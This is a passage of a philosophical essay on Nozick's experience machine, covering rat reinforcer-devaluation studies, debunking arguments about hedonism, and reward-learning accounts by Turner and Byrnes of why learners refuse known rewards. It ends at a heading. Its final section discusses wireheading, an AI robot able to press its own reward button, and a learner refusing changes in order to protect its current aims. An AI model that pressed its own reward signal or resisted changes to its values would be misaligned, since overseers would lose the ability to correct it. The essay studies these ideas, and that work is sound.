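Psychologists do this with rats by devaluing a food that the animals have learned to work for.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught half the rats to dislike the earned food and the other half to dislike the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the technique, in which rats eat the food and then receive an injection of lithium chloride that makes them ill.

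In the final test, the lever produced no food, so the rats couldn't learn to stop pressing by getting a disgusting pellet. They had to remember what pressing used to produce and how they felt about that food now. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing wasn't just because some rats felt worse about food in general.

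If the food had merely strengthened a tendency to press, both groups should have pressed equally. The rats must have been pressing to get that particular food.

With more practice, rats often keep pressing even when they would refuse to eat the pellets, as Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. In the usual setup, this habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses, but the number of rewards isn't all that matters. In one of his laboratory's experiments, pressing produced food only while a tone was on, and some tones ended before the rat had earned any. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats were still pressing because they wanted the food, not out of habit.

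His group then compared rats that earned food during every tone with rats that earned it during only half the tones, keeping the total number of rewards the same. Only the first group formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. But when the cue was a lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone, rats formed a habit either way.

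Bouton also reviews evidence that habits aren't permanent. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a rat act for a goal again, which suggests that practice suppresses the goal without erasing it.

The effect of practice has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. This is another reason to doubt that habit, in the strict sense, explains why people refuse the machine, since the question prompts them to stop and think.

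Still, persistence alone doesn't prove that someone values reality for its own sake, because a person who keeps choosing reality after it has stopped being rewarding may be acting out of habit, like the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it won't eat.

### A goal can lag behind the facts

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1991) found another reason why a rat may keep working for something that would now make it sick. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session, then immediately injected them with lithium chloride, which made them sick. When tested without sugar water, these rats pressed as much as rats that had been injected hours after the session, too late to link the illness to the drink. The rats injected immediately pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again between the illness and the test.

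Apparently, being ill changed how the sugar water would taste to the rats the next time, but they didn't value it differently until they tasted it and found that out. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. The same thing happens with hunger and thirst. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learn to press a lever for food while hungry don't press less when full until they have eaten the food while full and found it less good.

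Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness was paired with one of the rewards, they worked less for that reward, even though they never tasted it again. One difference was that Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to push open a panel to reach the drink after pressing the lever, and Rescorla's did not. Illness alone had reduced panel pushing in Balleine and Dickinson's rats. Perhaps actions close to the reward change at once, while more distant ones change only after the rat tastes the reward again.

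Balleine and colleagues tested this by making thirsty rats perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Illness alone reduced the second action but not the first. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. They suggest that cues directly drive the last action before a reward, while earlier actions depend on how much the animal has learned to value the goal. This may be why the salt-starved rats went straight to a lever that signaled salt, although in some other experiments salt-starved rats didn't repeat an action that had once produced salt.

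Dickinson drew on such results to develop a theory of what pleasure is for. As Garson explains it, an animal has two psychologies. One consists of reflexes, conditioned associations and habits, which mostly track what the body needs. The other consists of beliefs and goals, and is more flexible but can produce goals that harm the body. Pleasure and pain connect the two. When a rat drinks sugar water that its body now associates with poison, it feels sick, and the nausea lowers the value it places on getting sugar water.

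On this theory, animals typically want food and water rather than the pleasure of having them, and pleasure adjusts how much they want each thing. That fits reinforcement hedonism well. Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could also explain the experiments, so they support his view only if there are other reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

The theory may also give pleasure too large a role. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* points out that when animals learn what a new food does to their bodies, their enjoyment of the taste changes less than researchers expected, and much less than their desire for the food. If pleasure is slow to reflect what is good for the body, it can't be a very accurate guide for the animal's goals. The experiments also concern food and drink, and extending their results to something as abstract as contact with reality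 is a big step.

If the theory does extend that far, beliefs and experiences affect preferences differently. A new belief can remove an instrumental preference immediately, as when someone learns that the penicillin is poison. Changing what a person values as an end may take new experience. Someone who has never used the machine has only been told how good it is, and that may not change what they value as an end.

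### Twins with the same history

Suppose Ruth and Clara are twins who have had much the same pleasures and disappointments. Every Monday for ten years, a company has messaged them an offer of a permanent place in an experience machine, and they have both pressed "No", so they have the practice that people in surveys lack. One Monday they both learn that reality will never again bring them more pleasure than the machine.

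A twin who valued reality only as a means to pleasure now has no reason to press "No". She will accept if the machine is more pleasant and be indifferent if the two are equally pleasant. But a twin who presses "No" out of habit will probably do it again before she has thought about the news. A twin who values reality for its own sake, or who is attached to the life she knows, will also press "No". If both twins press "No" again, that rules out only the first of these four explanations, and their reasons may still differ. Bouton's rats show that the same number of rewards can produce habitual behavior in one animal and goal-directed behavior in another.

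Turning down extra pleasure doesn't show that someone really values reality. Nicholas McGinnis, in a blog post for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, describes the preference for reality as an "illusion cost", an amount to subtract from the value of any experience that isn't real. If this cost is c, Ruth should refuse until the machine offers more than c in extra pleasure, and if hedonism were true, c would be zero. This is a good way to measure how *much* someone cares about reality once you know that they do. But if Clara is pressing out of habit, she will also turn down extra pleasure, so she will seem to have an illusion cost too.

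A better test is to change what pressing "No" does. Suppose the company tells the twins that nobody can stay in reality any longer. "Yes" still leads to the blissful machine, but "No" now leads to a second machine that copies their present lives exactly. This is devaluation, except that the experimenter takes away contact with reality instead of spoiling food. A twin who pressed "No" for the sake of reality no longer has any reason to, while a twin who pressed it out of habit will keep doing so, at least until she stops to think.

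A twin who is attached to her familiar life will also keep pressing "No", because the copy preserves that life. To tell her apart from the twin with a habit, the company could go back to the original offer but require anyone who wants to stay in reality to cross town and sign a form. A habit of pressing a button on a phone shouldn't be enough to make someone do that.

| Why she has been refusing | Reality is no longer more pleasant | "No" leads to a copy of her life | Staying in reality requires a trip |
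|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to pleasure | Accepts, or doesn't care | Has no reason to press "No" | Doesn't bother |
| Out of habit | Presses "No" | Presses "No" | Probably doesn't go |
| Reality for its own sake | Presses "No" | Has no reason to press "No" | Goes |
| Attachment to the life she knows | Presses "No" | Presses "No" | Goes |

People who dread the tank would give the same answers as people who value reality, since both machines involve a tank. So would people who love someone in their real life, because the copy contains only imitations of their loved ones. Researchers could control for dread by having every participant spend an hour in a tank, whichever option they choose. To control for love, they would need participants who have nobody to stay for.

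The twins also have to believe what they are told and be moved by it. Rawlette (2010) warns in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* that telling people to ignore a practical consideration may not stop it from affecting their intuitions. Incentive learning suggests a further problem. Ruth might value reality only for the pleasure it brings, accept that the machine is better, and still not want it because she has never tried it. Like the thirsty rats, she may need to experience the reward before she wants it. A fair test would give each twin a week in the machine and ask her again after she comes out.

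Garson's view has a consequence that would take longer to observe. A twin who values reality for its own sake will refuse the machine on the Monday of the news, since her desire doesn't depend on which option is more pleasant. Reality may still bring her plenty of pleasure then. But suppose it later stops, and she no longer enjoys even the thought of facing facts. Reinforcement hedonism predicts that her preference will then fade. If it is just as strong ten years later, Allport would be right about her and Garson would be wrong.

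### A belief that nothing can shake

Stich's entrenched belief could explain why people refuse the machine, as well as why parents care for their children. Someone might want only pleasure but be unable to stop believing that shortcuts to it end badly. *Altruism and hedonism* suggests something close to this on the hedonist's behalf. On this view, we already know experience machines that fail, since a drug feels good for a while and a cake for ten seconds. We have learned from them to distrust easy pleasure, and we make up respectable reasons for refusing the perfect version.

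A person with such a belief would be hard to distinguish from someone who values reality for its own sake. She would refuse after hearing the news, because she couldn't really believe it. She might cross town to stay out of the machine. If both buttons led to machines, she might see no point in pressing "No".

One way to distinguish learned avoidance from valuing reality for its own sake is to ask about the past. Suppose Clara once spent a happy year alone in a cabin and now learns that the year may have been a simulation. The truth won't affect her future or change her memories. A belief that shortcuts end badly gives her no reason to care whether the year was real, because it is over and didn't end badly. If she still hopes it was real, she seems to want something besides pleasure.

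A hedonist could answer that she just wants the pleasant belief that it was real. But then we should ask, as Butler would, why that belief is pleasant.

### Is it really about power?

Alternatively, people may value reality only because it gives them power and security. Money, skills and allies are useful in nearly any situation, and the machine provides only the appearance of them. Someone in a tank can't escape a flood and has to trust whoever runs the equipment. Perhaps people learn to protect their ability to act, and refuse the machine because it would leave them helpless.

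This would explain why people dislike the machine even when they believe it will be pleasant, and why few of De Brigard's students would leave it for a prison, where they would have hardly any power. It explains the Monaco version less well. A multimillionaire has a lot of power, yet students were no more willing to leave for that life than for one they knew nothing about. But status quo bias could have hidden the effect, and the groups were small.

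Power is useful because of what it lets people do, but they can come to want it for itself, as Mill's miser wants money. If the same can happen with reality, people who first valued it for the power it gave them may now value it for its own sake. The suggestion that they value it only for power may then be wrong, even if the preference began that way. If people do value reality only for power, their preference is instrumental and should disappear when reality no longer offers any extra power.

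Nozick's result machine suggests a way to test this. Suppose the experience machine were paired with a result machine, so that when a user seemed to found a hospital inside the tank, a real hospital would open outside. Suppose also that the user's body were at least as safe as it would be at home. Someone who wanted only power and security would lose nothing by plugging in. A person who still refused might want to do things like founding the hospital herself, or to know the people in it.

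## If the preference for reality was learned, does reality still matter?

Suppose someone ran the twins' tests on thousands of people and found that most of them want contact with reality for its own sake, and that they came to want it because deception had usually ended badly for them. That would explain why they refuse the machine, but refusing could still be a mistake, because life in the machine might be better for them than the life they have.

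Whether they are mistaken depends partly on whether hedonism about well-being is true. Weijers and Nicholls set out what they think may be the best experience machine argument against it, from a 2013 paper by Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. A life in the machine would feel much better than a life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people still say they prefer reality, even when researchers tell them to ignore their responsibilities to others.
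3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for them in itself.
5. If reality is good for them in itself, pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well, so hedonism is false.

Status quo bias and worries about faulty machines are problems for steps 2 and 3, while a learning account is a problem for step 4. On this account, people value reality for its own sake because of their past experiences, which could have led them to value it even if reality were not good for them in itself.

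If a dozen people in an office say they smell gas, the obvious explanation is a leak. Their reports become much weaker evidence of one if it turns out that the building manager had just emailed everyone to watch out for the smell, because the email might have produced the reports with or without a leak. But there may still be a leak, and the email isn't evidence that the air is fine.

### Caring about something and benefiting from it

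Matthew Silverstein objects in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) to skipping the explanations and saying that if reality matters to people, then it matters. "Matters" can mean either that people care about something or that their lives go better because of it.

He imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. People don't enjoy smoking, but they neglect everything else for it and refuse a cure when offered one. They desire smoking for its own sake, but it doesn't seem to be good for them.

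The example is stronger because the smokers refuse the cure. If they wanted it, their craving would resemble that of the woman who asked her family to hide her stimulator, and a critic could say that they don't really endorse it. Still, the example persuades mostly because readers know about the chemical. It shows that a widespread desire *can* mislead people about what is good for them, so the question is whether the desire for reality has a similarly suspicious source.

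Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, argues that Nozick never meant to rely on people's desires. In 1989 Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asks readers whether they would plug in only to get them to judge that plugging in would not be best for someone. If so, an account of where the desire came from must also explain that judgement.

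### How the desire could arise without reality being good

Silverstein's account, based on the work of the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, is close to reinforcement hedonism. In his account, desires that bring happiness get stronger, and those that bring unhappiness get weaker. A student might take up philosophy because she enjoys it and later want to do it for its own sake. She would then carry on for a while even if it stopped making her happy.

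He adds the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to get much of it. Experience therefore weakens the direct pursuit of happiness and strengthens desires for things like friendship. It also teaches people that deception almost always ends in suffering, so they become strongly attached to reality.

People became attached to reality in a world where deception ends in suffering and pursuing happiness directly doesn't work. Neither is true in Nozick's machine, so Silverstein thinks the attachment is a poor guide to whether people should plug in. He doesn't want people to lose it, since it serves them well everywhere else.

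Buscicchi says that this argument requires people to be motivated only by pleasure, and that those who refuse the machine are counterexamples. This seems to misread Silverstein, who says that people want many things other than happiness, and want some of them more than happiness. He adds in a footnote that happiness need not be the only source of desires, as long as it is a major one.

How large a part it is affects how much evidence remains. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that reality is good in itself and that only pleasure is. How much people's desire for reality should change your mind depends on this ratio:

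probability that people would want reality if it is good in itself ÷ probability that they would want it if only pleasure is good

If learning would produce the desire either way, the ratio is 1 and you would stay at 50%. If learning explains much of the desire but not all of it, the two probabilities might be 80% and 60%. You would then move to about 57%, so the desire would still be weak evidence against hedonism. These numbers are only for illustration, as nobody knows the real ones.

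Silverstein also argues that if all our desires can be traced back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing that is good for us in itself. This bolder conclusion does require *all* desires to come from happiness, so the footnote's weaker claim can't support it.

Even if everyone learned to prefer reality, it wouldn't follow that reality doesn't matter. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, compares this kind of learning to evolution. Perhaps people value what they do because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but that doesn't show that their judgement that reproducing is good is more reliable than their other judgements. A process can shape people's values without promoting what is good for them.

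### Does the same reasoning debunk pleasure?

Silverstein's account begins with happiness, so it can't explain why people think happiness is good, but evolution could. Animals that enjoyed food and sex and hated injury presumably left more offspring, so their descendants would think pleasure is good whether or not it is good for them. If a suspicious origin is a reason to ignore the judgement that reality is good, it seems to be a reason to ignore the judgement that pleasure is good too.

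The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Lin cites, argues that evolution's influence on our values undermines the idea that some things are valuable independently of what anyone thinks. She says a parallel argument could start from any causal influence on our values, which would include learning. A hedonist who uses such arguments against the value of reality therefore needs to explain why they don't also undermine the value of pleasure. Bramble asks Silverstein to say which judgements about well-being remain trustworthy, and thinks his case for exempting happiness is underdeveloped.

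A hedonist could say that pleasure and pain are different because we don't need to infer their value. Someone with a migraine seems to learn that it is bad just by having it. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* grants that people's convictions about pleasure and pain are unusually strong, but questions whether those convictions come from an especially reliable source.

Even if they do, this would show only that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Hedonists also believe that nothing else is good or bad for a person in itself, which nobody can learn just by feeling pleasure or pain. To support this, they often argue that something can't harm you if it never affects your experience. Many people find that plausible, but it is also easy to debunk. Most things that harm us in ordinary life affect our experience sooner or later, so we could have come to believe this even if it has exceptions.

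### Judgements whose sources we can't see

Rawlette, who published her paper as Sharon Hewitt, raises a more modest doubt. As Buscicchi summarizes it, people judge the machine before reflecting on it and can't see where the judgement comes from, and thinking about it more may not help.

A judgement can be reliable even if we don't know its source. Most people can't say how they recognize their aunt in a crowd, but they usually get it right, and they can walk up to her to check. But nobody has an independent way to check whether a life in touch with reality is better for the person living it, so it is harder to know how much to trust the feeling that it is.

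Rawlette also argues that hedonism might justify treating things other than pleasure as ends. Suppose hedonism is true and a hedonist wants her daughter to be happy. She should probably raise her to love her friends and the truth for their own sake, because people who do tend to be happier. The daughter would then grow up to refuse the machine and find hedonism hard to believe. A well-informed hedonist should expect this reaction, so it can't be simple evidence that hedonism is false.

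It isn't evidence for hedonism, either, since a parent who thought reality was good in itself would raise her daughter the same way.

Bramble has two objections to such accounts that seem harder to answer. One is that they don't explain why wanting reality for yourself would make you think it is good for people in general. Someone can hate coriander without thinking that it makes everyone else's life worse. Perhaps people learned a general lesson from the start, because they saw deception harm others as well as themselves, but Silverstein doesn't work this out.

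Bramble also objects that he finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, yet doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. But if Rawlette is right, Bramble's introspection may not reliably show what produced his judgement. He might also have picked up the judgement from other people without ever acquiring the desire.

### Two lives that feel the same

Other philosophers have tried to set desires and choices aside. Roger Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, describes someone who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. A second person has exactly the same experiences in a machine. According to hedonism, the two lives are equally good for the people living them, but most readers seem to think the first is better. Crisp defends hedonism in the paper and presents the comparison as an objection hedonists need to answer.

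Shelly Kagan made a similar comparison in 1994 without a machine. Two businessmen live lives that feel the same to them, and both die believing that their families love them and that their community respects them. One was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children were using him, and his business partner was stealing from the company.

Lin thinks this kind of comparison is the best way to use the experience machine. Nobody enters or leaves a machine, so a preference for the familiar can't affect the answer. The argument also doesn't depend on what anyone wants or would choose. He concludes that the argument gives people some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't refute it.

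Comparing two lives that feel identical avoids several problems with Nozick's version, but the intuition it produces can still be debunked. Childhood experience of lies that ended badly could make someone pity the deceived businessman just as easily as it could make them refuse a machine. The comparison may also be less persuasive than Nozick's original. Bramble finds it much more intuitive that two lives that feel the same are equally good than that plugging in halfway through a life would be best. Rowland's survey suggests that most people disagree with him that the two lives are equally good.

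Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) explain the judgement differently. According to Buscicchi, they point out that only the novelist and scientist in the real world, not the one in the machine, makes other people's lives better. Readers may therefore be noticing that the real-world life is *morally* better and mistaking this for its being better for the person living it.

This seems a good reply to Crisp's example, but Kagan's is harder to explain in this way. The deceived businessman lives in the real world, and he may do even more for other people than the man whose family loves him, because many people are taking his money. Moral feelings could still affect the judgement, because readers disapprove of the wife and the business partner. We can remove that influence too by comparing a castaway who spends 30 contented years alone on an island growing tomatoes with another who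 only has the experience of doing so. Nobody else benefits from the real tomatoes and nobody is betrayed, so anyone who still thinks the first castaway had a better life isn't giving him credit for helping others.

They could be responding to how admirable his life is. Silverstein notes that a life can be admirable, or a good example of what human beings can do, without being good for the person who lives it. The first castaway did learn to grow tomatoes, which they could admire. It is hard to imagine two equally admirable lives that differ in contact with reality, so this explanation may be impossible to rule out.

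Fred Feldman tries to keep both hedonism and the judgement about the businessman. He suggests that pleasure adds more to a life when the person is pleased about something true. This would make the deceived man's life worse even though it felt the same. But critics doubt that this is still hedonism, since it makes well-being depend on facts that never affect how a person's life feels.

### When reality costs nothing

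Weijers and Nicholls think comparisons like these suffer from the freebie problem, meaning that people give up nothing by choosing reality, so even a hedonist with only slight doubts should choose it.

Suppose that *p* is how likely you think it is that reality is good for you in itself, *v* is how much it is worth if it is, and *d* is how much extra pleasure the machine offers. If you treat uncertainty about value like any other uncertainty, you should choose reality when

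*p* × *v* > *d*

When the lives are equally pleasant, *d* is zero, and any *p* above zero is enough to justify choosing reality. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should therefore choose reality, as should someone who is sure that hedonism is false, so you can't tell them apart by this choice. They differ in how much pleasure they would give up for reality. If reality would be worth 20 units of pleasure if it is good in itself, the first person would give up at most 1 unit for it, and the second up to 20.

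Weijers and Nicholls reverse the example to show that they aren't giving hedonism special treatment. They compare two lives in which people get exactly what they want, but one is much happier. Even someone who thinks that getting what you want is all that matters should choose the happier life, in case that view is wrong.

The objection works well against questions about which life to choose, such as Rowland's, but less well against Lin's question about which life is better. A person can buy fire insurance without believing that her house will burn down, and a hedonist can choose reality to be safe without believing that it is better. Weijers and Nicholls say that choosing a life and judging it better are equivalent in most cases, but they aren't here, although people answering a survey may confuse them.

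They suggest asking people to rate, from 1 to 10, a very happy life spent entirely in a machine and a slightly happy life lived in reality. This allows ties and tests reality against pleasure. However, they would accept hedonism as refuted unless the *vast majority* rated the machine life higher. That seems too harsh, since hedonism would be rejected even if 60% of people rated the machine life higher. The ratings also can't show whether people are judging what is good for someone or responding to what they have learned to fear.

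### People who want the machine

Many philosophers who reject hedonism prefer the desire theory, according to which people's lives go well when they get what they want. This theory easily explains why the experience machine is bad for those who refuse it. The desire machine example is an objection to the theory.

The theory has more trouble with people who would happily plug in. If a man wants only pleasant experiences, it implies that the machine would be good for him. Bramble finds this hard to accept, because we tend to feel that such people are making a mistake and would be missing something. He therefore suggests that the experience machine is an objection to both hedonism and desire theories. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) similarly concludes that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories.

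Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that desire theorists can't use the thought experiment, because asking people what they would choose already assumes that well-being consists in getting what they want. But if Bramble is right that Nozick asked the question only to prompt a judgement, asking it doesn't require that assumption.

If the preference for reality is learned, it is especially doubtful that the man who wants to plug in is making a mistake. Someone whose experience has taught her to hate deception may find it hard to imagine that he would lose nothing he cares about. He also seems less clearly mistaken if he is in constant pain and has nobody who would miss him. Desire theorists can reasonably say that the machine would be good for him.

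A more relaxed view, which avoids most of the argument, is that people can care about contact with reality without claiming that it improves their lives, and that people who don't care about it aren't making a mistake. A woman tracing her family tree might turn down a flattering invented one, even if she would forget that it was invented. She can want to know who her great-grandparents were without believing that knowing will be good for her.

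On this view, people may care about reality, as they may care about many other things, but they don't have to. The view doesn't settle whether hedonism is true, and it is little help in deciding what is best for another person, such as a child too young to have a preference. But it explains how people could accept everything Silverstein says about their past and still refuse the machine without being confused.

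The learning explanation also gives people a reason to work out what they actually care about. In a later blog post, *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine whose users share one virtual world, where they make friends with each other and where climbing Kilimanjaro takes as much skill and planning as it does in reality. He finds it hard to see why being in the real world should matter in itself. Someone who learned only that deception ends badly might not object to this machine if she knew what it was.

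### Finding out that you learned it

Suppose Miriam's father hid his gambling debts for years, and the family lost their house. She has hated comforting lies ever since. She later realizes this is why she would refuse the experience machine, and wonders whether she still should.

If Silverstein is right, she should plug in if she is ever offered a perfect machine. Nobody is offering her one, so her daily life doesn't need to change. She should keep her dislike of lies, because the next person who hides debts from her will probably cost her money too.

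If Nozick is right, reality is good for a person however she came to want it. Discovering that she learned the preference can't change that, but it can make her less sure of it. Suppose she thinks that reality, if good in itself, is worth 20 units of pleasure, and her confidence that it is good in itself drops from 80% to 50%. The most pleasure she should give up for it then drops from 16 units to 10. She might now accept a machine life much more pleasant than her own, but she should still refuse one that is only slightly more pleasant.

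On the simplest desire theory, it doesn't matter where Miriam's desire for reality came from, as long as she still has it. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed, so for them it matters whether she still wants reality now that she knows about her father. On both versions, it is unclear whether she should accept a treatment that would remove the desire, since she would then want to plug in and would get what she wanted. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* discusses whether someone who accepts a desire theory should therefore want to want the machine. As with the desire machine, the answer depends on whether Miriam should judge the change by her present desires or her later ones.

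If caring about reality is optional, she can decide whether to keep caring. She might conclude that she was only afraid of being ruined, and that a safe machine would be fine. Or she might find that she would still want to know the truth about her father even if not knowing could no longer harm her.

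## How can a learner driven by reward refuse a reward it knows about?

If Miriam learned to hate comforting lies, then experience can shape what people want, supposedly in large part through reward. Yet most people refuse heroin, which is puzzling. If brains learn to pursue whatever brings reward, then knowing that heroin brings an enormous amount of it should apparently be enough to make people want it.

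The AI researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes have given reasons to think that even a learner whose every aim came from reward can know about a large reward, be able to get it, and still turn it down. If so, people's refusal of drugs or the experience machine doesn't prove that brains fail to learn from reward, or that a love of reality overrules what they have learned.

### The reward comes after the choice

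*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. None of those thoughts has to be about reward. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something a learner must already want.

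He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to give it reward whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot gets good at spotting trash and picking it up. Later it works out that it could press the button itself, and that doing so would make it more likely to press it again. But past rewards have strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about reward, so this discovery gives it no motive to press the button.

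Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, makes a similar argument about learners that plan ahead. (RL, or reinforcement learning, is learning from reward.) He divides such a learner into an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The agent has a model of the world and chooses the plan it finds most desirable. The demon compares how much the agent desired something with how much reward it brought. If the agent had 10 points of desire for an event and the reward was −5, the demon reduces the desire. It doesn't understand the world, so it may adjust the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment.

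The agent's desires are its value function, and the demon is the rule that updates them. Byrnes assumes that the agent can't ask what the reward for an untried plan would be. It has to carry out the plan and see. When someone offers a person heroin, things therefore happen in this order:

1. The person imagines accepting.
2. Their value function, as past experience has left it, rates the plan.
3. They accept or refuse according to the rating.
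4. If they accept, the drug produces reward, which changes the rating for next time.

Someone who refuses never gets to step 4. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, uses addictive drugs as his example of a conflict between reward and the value function. The drug would bring a high reward, but the person refuses it because their value function rates the plan of taking it as bad.

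The belief that heroin is extremely rewarding is part of the person's model of the world, like the belief that it comes from poppies. It can raise or lower heroin's rating in step 2. Someone whose brother was addicted, for example, may fear heroin mainly because it is so rewarding.

### One dose, then another

A simple learning rule shows how this could work in numbers:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

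Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 6. She has never tried a certain drug, but she values it at −5 because of what she has heard about it. Its actual reward would be 100. Her learning rate is 0.1, so each experience moves her estimate of its value a tenth of the way toward the reward she got.

She prefers her friends by 11 points, so she refuses. If she takes the drug once, perhaps because someone pressures her, its value rises to −5 + 0.1 × 105 = 5.5, and she still slightly prefers her friends. After a second dose, the value is 5.5 + 0.1 × 94.5 = 14.95, and she prefers the drug. By the tenth dose, it is about 63.

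The drug's reward was always 100, and she could have known that before she started taking it, but only taking it changed the number that guides her choices.

After the first dose, small differences can decide whether she takes the drug again. If her next evening with friends is dull and brings no reward, the value she assigns to seeing them falls from 6 to 5.4, and she will choose the drug without anyone pressuring her. If the warnings had been a little milder and left the drug's value at −4, one dose would have raised it to 6.4, above the value of seeing her friends.

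This example makes addiction look almost inevitable after two doses, but about four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. The example also leaves out the hangovers, arrests and arguments that real drugs bring. Most of Lenoir and Ahmed's rats preferred sweet water to cocaine, so for them a dose can't have been worth anything like 16 times as much as the water.

The model also doesn't explain where the −5 came from. In simple reward learning, an untried option starts with whatever value the programmer gives it. A person's initial estimate has to come from something else, such as a school talk or an addicted uncle. The same mechanism would make a teenager want heroin if she had only heard it described as glamorous.

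Salt-starved rats are a complication, because they immediately wanted a lever that had never brought them anything good. Byrnes deals with such cases by dividing the value function into two layers. One layer learns to predict what a plan will do to the body, such as lead to eating salt. The other, in the brainstem and hypothalamus, sets how much that is worth given what the body needs now. A rat can therefore want salt it has never enjoyed. Presumably, rats evolved a way to recognize that they need salt, but people didn't evolve a way to recognize heroin from a description of it.

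### An agent that knows every reward in advance

The woman would go straight to the drug if she chose her actions using certain algorithms, such as value iteration. This algorithm is given the rewards for every situation and what each action leads to. It keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for the situations that can follow it. A large reward in one situation therefore raises the value of every situation from which the agent could reach it.

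Suppose the drug is ten days' travel away, and the agent counts a reward as 10% smaller for each day it has to wait. Staying home with friends is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on, which adds up to 60. Living next to the drug and taking it every day is worth 1,000. Once the table stops changing, being one day's travel from the drug is worth 900, two days 810, and ten days about 349. Since 349 is more than 60, the agent sets out for the drug. It does this without ever having tried the drug, and a warning about addiction makes a difference only if it changes the rewards in the table.

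Turner uses a similar example, with cocaine on the other side of the world, to explain why mathematical guarantees about reward learning don't apply to people. Many trial-and-error learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the most rewarding behavior eventually, but only if they keep trying every action in every situation, which would soon kill a person.

The woman and the value-iteration agent "know" that the drug's reward is 100 in different senses. The agent uses the number to calculate which actions to take, while the woman can believe this fact about the drug without wanting it.

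### Refusing in order to keep your aims

The explanation so far is that the woman refuses because she dislikes the idea of the drug. A learner that can foresee its own future may refuse even if a single dose appeals to it.

Suppose the woman is curious, and an evening on the drug is worth 8 to her now, compared with 6 for an evening with her friends. She expects that once the novelty wears off, further evenings on the drug will be worth nothing by her present standards. If she thinks only about tonight, she will take the drug. That dose would raise the value of an evening on the drug to 17.2 for her, so she would take it again tomorrow and the night after.

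If she foresees this, she can compare the next ten evenings. They are worth 60 if she spends them with her friends but only 8 if she takes the drug, because the first satisfies her curiosity and the other nine are worth nothing to her. So she stays away. This argument works only if she judges those evenings by her current values, because by the values she would have once hooked, taking the drug every night would look wonderful.

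Defenders of the desire theory had to decide which of the same two standards *should* count when they discussed the desire machine. A planner of the kind Byrnes describes has no such choice, because it has only its present value function when it decides.

A learner that stops caring about something usually stops bringing it about, so almost any aim gives the learner a reason to protect that aim. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who has come to care about dogs can refuse the wire because she foresees that she would neglect them once addicted, even if she doesn't think wireheading is unreal or undignified.

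But the learner has to foresee the effects before its first dose. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an artificial learner until it can predict what pressing the button would do, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

This reason for refusing heroin is instrumental, because the woman is protecting other things she wants. If a drug could give the same reward without changing her aims, the reason would disappear. It also applies poorly to Nozick's machine, which isn't supposed to change what its users want. The machine would still stop a dog lover from looking after any dogs, but that matters to her only if she wants actual dogs to be well, and not just to have the experience of looking after them.

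People sometimes go further and change the reward itself. Byrnes mentions that some alcoholics take disulfiram and some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone. Disulfiram makes people feel sick when they drink by blocking the enzyme that works poorly in people who flush from alcohol. Naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. If it cut the drug's reward in the example from 100 to zero after the person had taken two doses of the drug, the drug's value would fall below that of an evening with friends after nine more doses.

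Someone who already prefers the drug may still agree to take naltrexone if her desires are inconsistent. She would refuse if she had a single number for each option, but Byrnes expects the demon's edits to leave desires inconsistent, so that a plan can seem attractive when the agent thinks about it in one way and unattractive in another. A man may take the pill at breakfast, when he is thinking about his job, and regret it by evening. The woman who asked her family to hide her brain stimulator and later demanded it back seems to have been in a similar position.

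### Why people want candy and not a brain signal

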